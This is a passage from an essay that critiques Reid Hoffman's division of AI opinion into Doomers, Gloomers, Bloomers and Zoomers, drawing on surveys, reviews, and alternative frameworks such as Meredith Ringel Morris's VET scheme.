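Among Zoomers, 67% said they had extensive familiarity with generative AI, compared with 16% of Doomers. Using AI might make people trust its developers, or people who already trust them might use it more. Technical jobs could also explain both the trust and the use. The Doomer figure represents only about 19 people, and familiarity was self-reported.

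The respondents were employees, so the results are little evidence of what students, pensioners or people who have lost their jobs think. Some respondents may also have understood "developers" to mean their own company's software team. Trusting colleagues to build a tool quickly is a much smaller commitment than trusting OpenAI to decide how fast AI should advance.

The survey is two years old, and McKinsey does not appear to have repeated the four-way question. For *The State of Organizations 2026*, McKinsey (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 organisational leaders about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, 27% expected AI to work as an autonomous teammate within one or two years, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over. The younger group, zoomers in the generational sense, were thus more likely to expect autonomous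 AI soon, but this does not make them Zoomers in Hoffman's sense, because a Gloomer could expect the same thing and dread it.

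## Objections to dividing opinion into these four groups

### Hoffman in the middle

Hoffman defined the four groups and then placed himself in the one that sounds most sensible, the Bloomers. An unsigned review of *Superagency* on PrometheusRoot, a website that reviews books about AI, objects to this and calls presenting oneself as "the reasonable middle" a familiar Silicon Valley move. Hoffman's critics seem not to have noticed that his definitions make this easier by giving Doomers, Gloomers and Zoomers one conviction each, and Bloomers a conviction with a sensible qualification. The November 2025 summary, also titled *Superagency*, asks readers which group "feels more reasonable" and immediately picks the Bloomers.

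A different choice of groups would put Hoffman at the optimistic end. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes techno-utopians who think everyone will gain from AI, pessimists who think everyone will lose, and people in between who try to work out who will gain and who will lose. He cites Hoffman's book as an example of techno-utopianism, alongside Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The citation is only a footnote, and an imprecise one, since it also lists Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which contains at least as much warning as celebration. Hoffman is in the middle of his own division partly because he included the Zoomers, without whom he would be at its optimistic end.

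He also has a financial stake in how people see AI. Besides his ties to Microsoft and OpenAI, he co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi, and Manas AI, which looks for cancer drugs. He launched Manas the day before his book came out. Co-founding such companies is consistent with being a Bloomer, since a Bloomer wants more AI soon, though Wharton Magazine's *Are You Ready to Embrace AI?* remarked that the label "seems at odds" with it. The more serious concern is that his investments are probably worth more if regulation stays light, and his four groups make light regulation look like the moderate choice.

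The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher. In *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) bring up Hoffman's investments, and Hanna guesses that he wrote the book to reassure other investors who were losing confidence. Her evidence is that several prominent people had doubted AI's returns, but this doesn't show why Hoffman wrote the book.

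In the introduction that Griscom published, Hoffman answers that his involvement makes him better informed, because he has watched the progress at first hand, and gives him a reason to stay alert to dangers, because he wants the technology to succeed. At the Council on Foreign Relations he went further and said that people from the industry must help guide regulation because "nobody else actually really understands it".

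His knowledge helps him judge how a laboratory tests a model or what a safety plan should contain, but it gives him no special insight into what happens to a translator who loses her work. He also has a real motive to prevent harm, though it is stronger for some harms than for others. An investor has strong reason to prevent a disaster that would scare off customers or provoke strict laws, but much less reason to prevent harm to people who will never be customers and can't trace the cause of what happened to them.

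PrometheusRoot's reviewer complains that Hoffman's answer is exactly what a biased person would say, but an unbiased person would say it too. A better test is whether Hoffman ever argues against his own interests. His caution about open weights is weak evidence that he is unbiased, because free models compete with the ones that OpenAI and Microsoft sell. His support for towns that turn down data centres is stronger evidence, because Microsoft builds them.

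People can also use Hoffman's terms without agreeing that the Bloomers have the balance right. On the day of publication, he asked Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state, where she stood. *Doomers, Bloomers, and Zoomers* (Grindlinger, 2025) reports that she put herself "somewhere between a Bloomer and a Gloomer". She liked the optimism but worried about people who drive off a cliff because they don't see the kerb.

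### Names that people did not choose

Some people hear the labels as insults. Hoffman replies that Doomers use the word for themselves, and some do. But the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that it poorly describes what most people who worry about AI safety believe. Apart from a handful of internet personalities, he said, few of them say that humanity is doomed. They think a powerful technology could doom humanity if its developers are reckless, so developers should be careful. He pointed out that an unregulated electricity market would also cause pollution and deaths, but nobody calls the people who want to regulate it "electricity doomers".

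Hoffman cites the habit of quoting a p(doom) as evidence, but it supports Yglesias at least as well. In *VET*, a paper on how people talk about AI, Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given figures of 10%, 20% and even 50%. She puts the figure in a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of stopping AI, at nearly 100%. Someone who says 10% thinks humanity will very probably survive, so "Doomer" is a strange name for them, even though they have good reason to want precautions.

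The book can also be unfair to the arguments. The 2023 open letter that Musk signed asked developers to make powerful systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a passage that Bender read out, Hoffman and Beato treat this as a demand to withhold a technology until everyone is certain that it will never do harm. But that standard does not require certainty, and courts routinely convict people without it. Bender, who has no sympathy for the letter, still called their response ridiculous.

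Hoffman's defence doesn't cover the Gloomers. Hanna said the Gloomers are "probably us", but she was recognising herself in someone else's description, and Bender added that the book misrepresents what the two of them would ask for. In Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025), Hoffman said that a Gloomer thinks harm is coming and is "just gloomy about it", which describes a mood rather than an argument. Zoomers already called themselves accelerationists, and their new label is milder than "Gloomer", though it does suggest someone moving too fast to look around.

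Hoffman's introduction gives another reason to doubt that the group names are neutral, one that his critics don't seem to have raised. He calls people who feared the printing press "doom-mongers" and describes the fears about automation in the 1950s as "doom and gloom". He presents both groups as wrong, which leads readers to expect the same of the Doomers and Gloomers when he introduces them.

Hoffman is more generous to Doomers in person. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he talks to them and thinks it is good that they raise their case. When the presider asked him to argue for their side, he summarized it fairly, saying that machines much smarter than people might serve hostile people or decide that humans are in the way.

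### Forecasts, values and policies

One objection is that each label combines a forecast of what AI will do, a judgement about which outcomes matter most, and a policy. No reviewer seems to have made this objection in full, though Yglesias and Morris each make part of it.

The Doomer label combines a forecast about AI's risks with a view on whether to stop developing it. Hoffman accepts that AI adds a new existential risk, so judged by his forecast alone he could be a Doomer, but he isn't one because he doesn't want to stop development.

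Two people can also make the same predictions about AI and end up in opposite groups. Suppose both think there is a 90% chance that AI will cure most diseases and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. One cares most about people who are ill now and wants AI developed as fast as possible. The other gives great weight to the generations who would never be born and wants a pause. Hoffman would presumably call the first a Zoomer and the second a Doomer, which wrongly suggests that they disagree about what AI will do. They might still disagree about whether to pause even if new evidence changed both their forecasts.

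People who expect both great benefits and a risk of extinction are not rare. Morris counts essays by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman as AI hype, but she also names both men in her discussion of AI doom, because they signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She adds that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was not zero. Griscom, who published Hoffman's introduction, wrote that he himself alternates between excitement about what AI could do fairly soon and concern about its long-term dangers, so he doesn't clearly belong in any of the four groups.

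Hoffman also has no group for people who doubt that AI is very capable. Yglesias thinks most opponents of the "doomers" have this doubt. He sees them as sceptics about superintelligence rather than optimists, with the same opinions about AI that they have about cryptocurrency or smartphones. A start-up founder who sees AI as a useful new kind of software, and wants no special rules for it, might be mistaken for a Zoomer even though she expects nothing dramatic from it.

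"Gloomer" covers both people who think AI does most jobs badly and people who fear it will soon do them all well. Both may expect lay-offs, since employers can replace staff with AI even if it does the work worse. But they would want different remedies. Those who think AI does jobs badly might tell employers not to buy it, while those who expect it to do every job well would be more interested in how people without work will live.

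Evidence can settle this disagreement, and it has moved against the doubters. Early in 2026, *AI Doomer Doublethink*, in the newsletter Internet of Bugs, argued that because a group of coding agents had done badly at writing a C compiler, a well-understood kind of program, there was no reason to think they could improve their own code. By June, Morris could cite a score of 87.6% on a standard test of software engineering and new solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics. A Gloomer convinced by this would have to change her forecast a great deal. She might still distrust AI companies, though, and Hoffman's scheme would still label her a Gloomer, which would hide the change.

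PrometheusRoot's reviewer thinks the four groups leave out people whose first question is who AI will harm earliest and most. Someone can believe that AI's total gains will far exceed its harms and still object if shareholders get the gains and office workers get the harms. Hoffman would probably reply, as he did on Tech Stuff, that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had the same iPhone as an Uber driver. That is a good point about access to the product, but equal access to AI doesn't help the driver much if AI also puts the driver out of work.

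The best defence of combining forecasts, values and policies in one label is that Hoffman was describing camps in a public debate. The book calls the groups "key constituencies", and political parties combine the same things. People still use the word "conservative" even though some conservatives disagree about taxes. This is a reasonable defence of using the labels to describe groups, but a person's label still doesn't show what she in particular believes.

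### Two kinds of Gloomer

Accounts of the book disagree about what a Gloomer is, which affects who counts as an opponent of the Zoomers. In some, Gloomers want the government to act. Grindlinger writes that they favour "stringent regulatory controls" without rejecting AI outright, and the Kirkus reviewer of *Superagency* describes them as people who "favor official oversight". In others, they have more or less given up. On Tech Stuff, Hoffman describes Gloomers as expecting unemployment and perhaps damage to democracy, "but it's gonna happen anyway". Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* says they believe in an "inevitable march toward job loss", and the podcast hosts who called the groups "AI religions" in *Superagency* mention the Gloomers' resignation. Accounts of both kinds date from the last days of January 2025, so the difference is not simply the result of Hoffman changing his mind.

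A legislator who wants independent audits of hiring software is a Gloomer by Grindlinger's definition. She is also the Zoomers' most direct opponent, because she wants public officials to make decisions that Zoomers would leave to developers. A resigned Gloomer hardly opposes Zoomers. He disagrees with them about whether the future will be good, but he proposes nothing that would slow developers down.

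If all Gloomers were like him, only the Doomers, who want development to stop, would still oppose the Zoomers on policy. The legislator would have to join the Bloomers, who accept some regulation but probably less than she wants. Bloomers would then look like the only alternative to a ban or unregulated development.

Bender similarly complains that the book's later chapters merge Doomers and Gloomers into people who want regulation to stop everything, and that they offer a choice between permissionless innovation and a rule that nobody may build anything until it is completely safe. "That's never been the range of options available," she said. The Kirkus reviewer also criticizes the book for false dichotomies.

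Hoffman could answer that one person may be both kinds of Gloomer, since a campaigner can want strict rules and also expect lobbyists to defeat them. But this doesn't fit Bender and Hanna, who recognised themselves in the label. According to KQED, they want people to question the idea that AI is inevitable.

### Other ways to divide opinion

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, avoids some of these problems by designing her VET framework to sort statements. She asks how good or bad a statement makes AI seem (valence), how capable and reliable it makes AI seem (effectiveness), and how quickly it suggests AI will improve, spread and affect society (trajectory). She uses the answers to identify four common narratives in the American media.

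| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Andreessen's manifesto |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky's book |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | An essay comparing AI to electricity |

On Tech Stuff, Hoffman summarised the Zoomer view as the belief that the good in AI outweighs the possible harm by so much that people should hit the accelerator. This view is Hype, since its valence is very positive and Hoffman's examples from medicine and education imply that AI works well. Its trajectory is less clear, because Morris uses trajectory to mean a prediction and "hit the accelerator" expresses a wish. A Zoomer might expect slow progress because he thinks regulators are in the way.

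Morris's scheme gives opinions about capability their own place, so Bender and Hanna no longer share a group with people who fear AI because it works so well. Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?* shows why this matters. Its line from doom to bloom places Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks AI is an overblown bubble, between Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence. Only the site's other measure, "civilizational change", separates Zitron from the other two. Sorting statements rather than people also lets Morris put Altman's essay under Hype and his signature under Doom without deciding which group Altman belongs to.

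The Hype category doesn't distinguish between views on policy. It includes both Amodei's essay and Andreessen's manifesto, although Amodei has called for slower development and Andreessen thinks delay kills people. It would also include Hoffman's prediction of a medical assistant on every phone.

Morris's four narratives also don't cover all eight combinations of answers to her three two-answer questions, and some of the missing ones are common. Many critics think AI works badly but is spreading fast anyway. Morris notices this tension but still puts them under Denial. She also finds that all four narratives exaggerate something, which makes her own position the balanced one, so the objection to Hoffman placing himself in the middle applies to her too.

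Internet of Bugs divides opinion differently, into Accelerationists, Doomers, Cheerleaders and Skeptics. Accelerationists want artificial superintelligence as soon as possible, because they believe in it or expect to make money from it. Skeptics, including the author, want society to deal first with the harm AI is doing now. Cheerleaders are trusted people with large audiences who, despite the name, usually spread the Doomers' stories about superintelligence and only occasionally the Accelerationists'.

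The Zoomer statement's place on this list depends on who makes it. An investor who wants superintelligence would count as an Accelerationist for making it, while a popular presenter who merely passes it on would count as a Cheerleader. Classifying by speaker helps show how an opinion spreads and who profits from it, but it reveals less about the opinion itself. A Zoomer who wants better medicine quickly but has no interest in superintelligence has no obvious place on the list.

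The newsletter's author also suspects that Accelerationists and Doomers belong to a single camp. Bender and Hanna, according to KQED, likewise call AI's boosters and its doomers flip sides of the same coin. The newsletter's argument starts from the Doomers' belief that superintelligence could kill everyone. According to the argument, no government could ban it everywhere or check that others were obeying a ban, and only another superintelligence could defend against a hostile one. The safest course would therefore be to build a friendly one first, which Accelerationists already want to do. Doomers can reject the claim about checking, since training the most powerful models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. If the argument did succeed, the Zoomers' real opponents would be the Skeptics, whom Hoffman calls Gloomers.

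Neither Morris's scheme nor Internet of Bugs's reliably separates Zoomers from Bloomers. Morris doesn't consider who people think should make the rules, and Internet of Bugs classifies people only by whether they want superintelligence soon. Hoffman, a Bloomer, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it isn't clear AI will ever become superintelligent, so he might not count as an Accelerationist, but a Zoomer could say the same.
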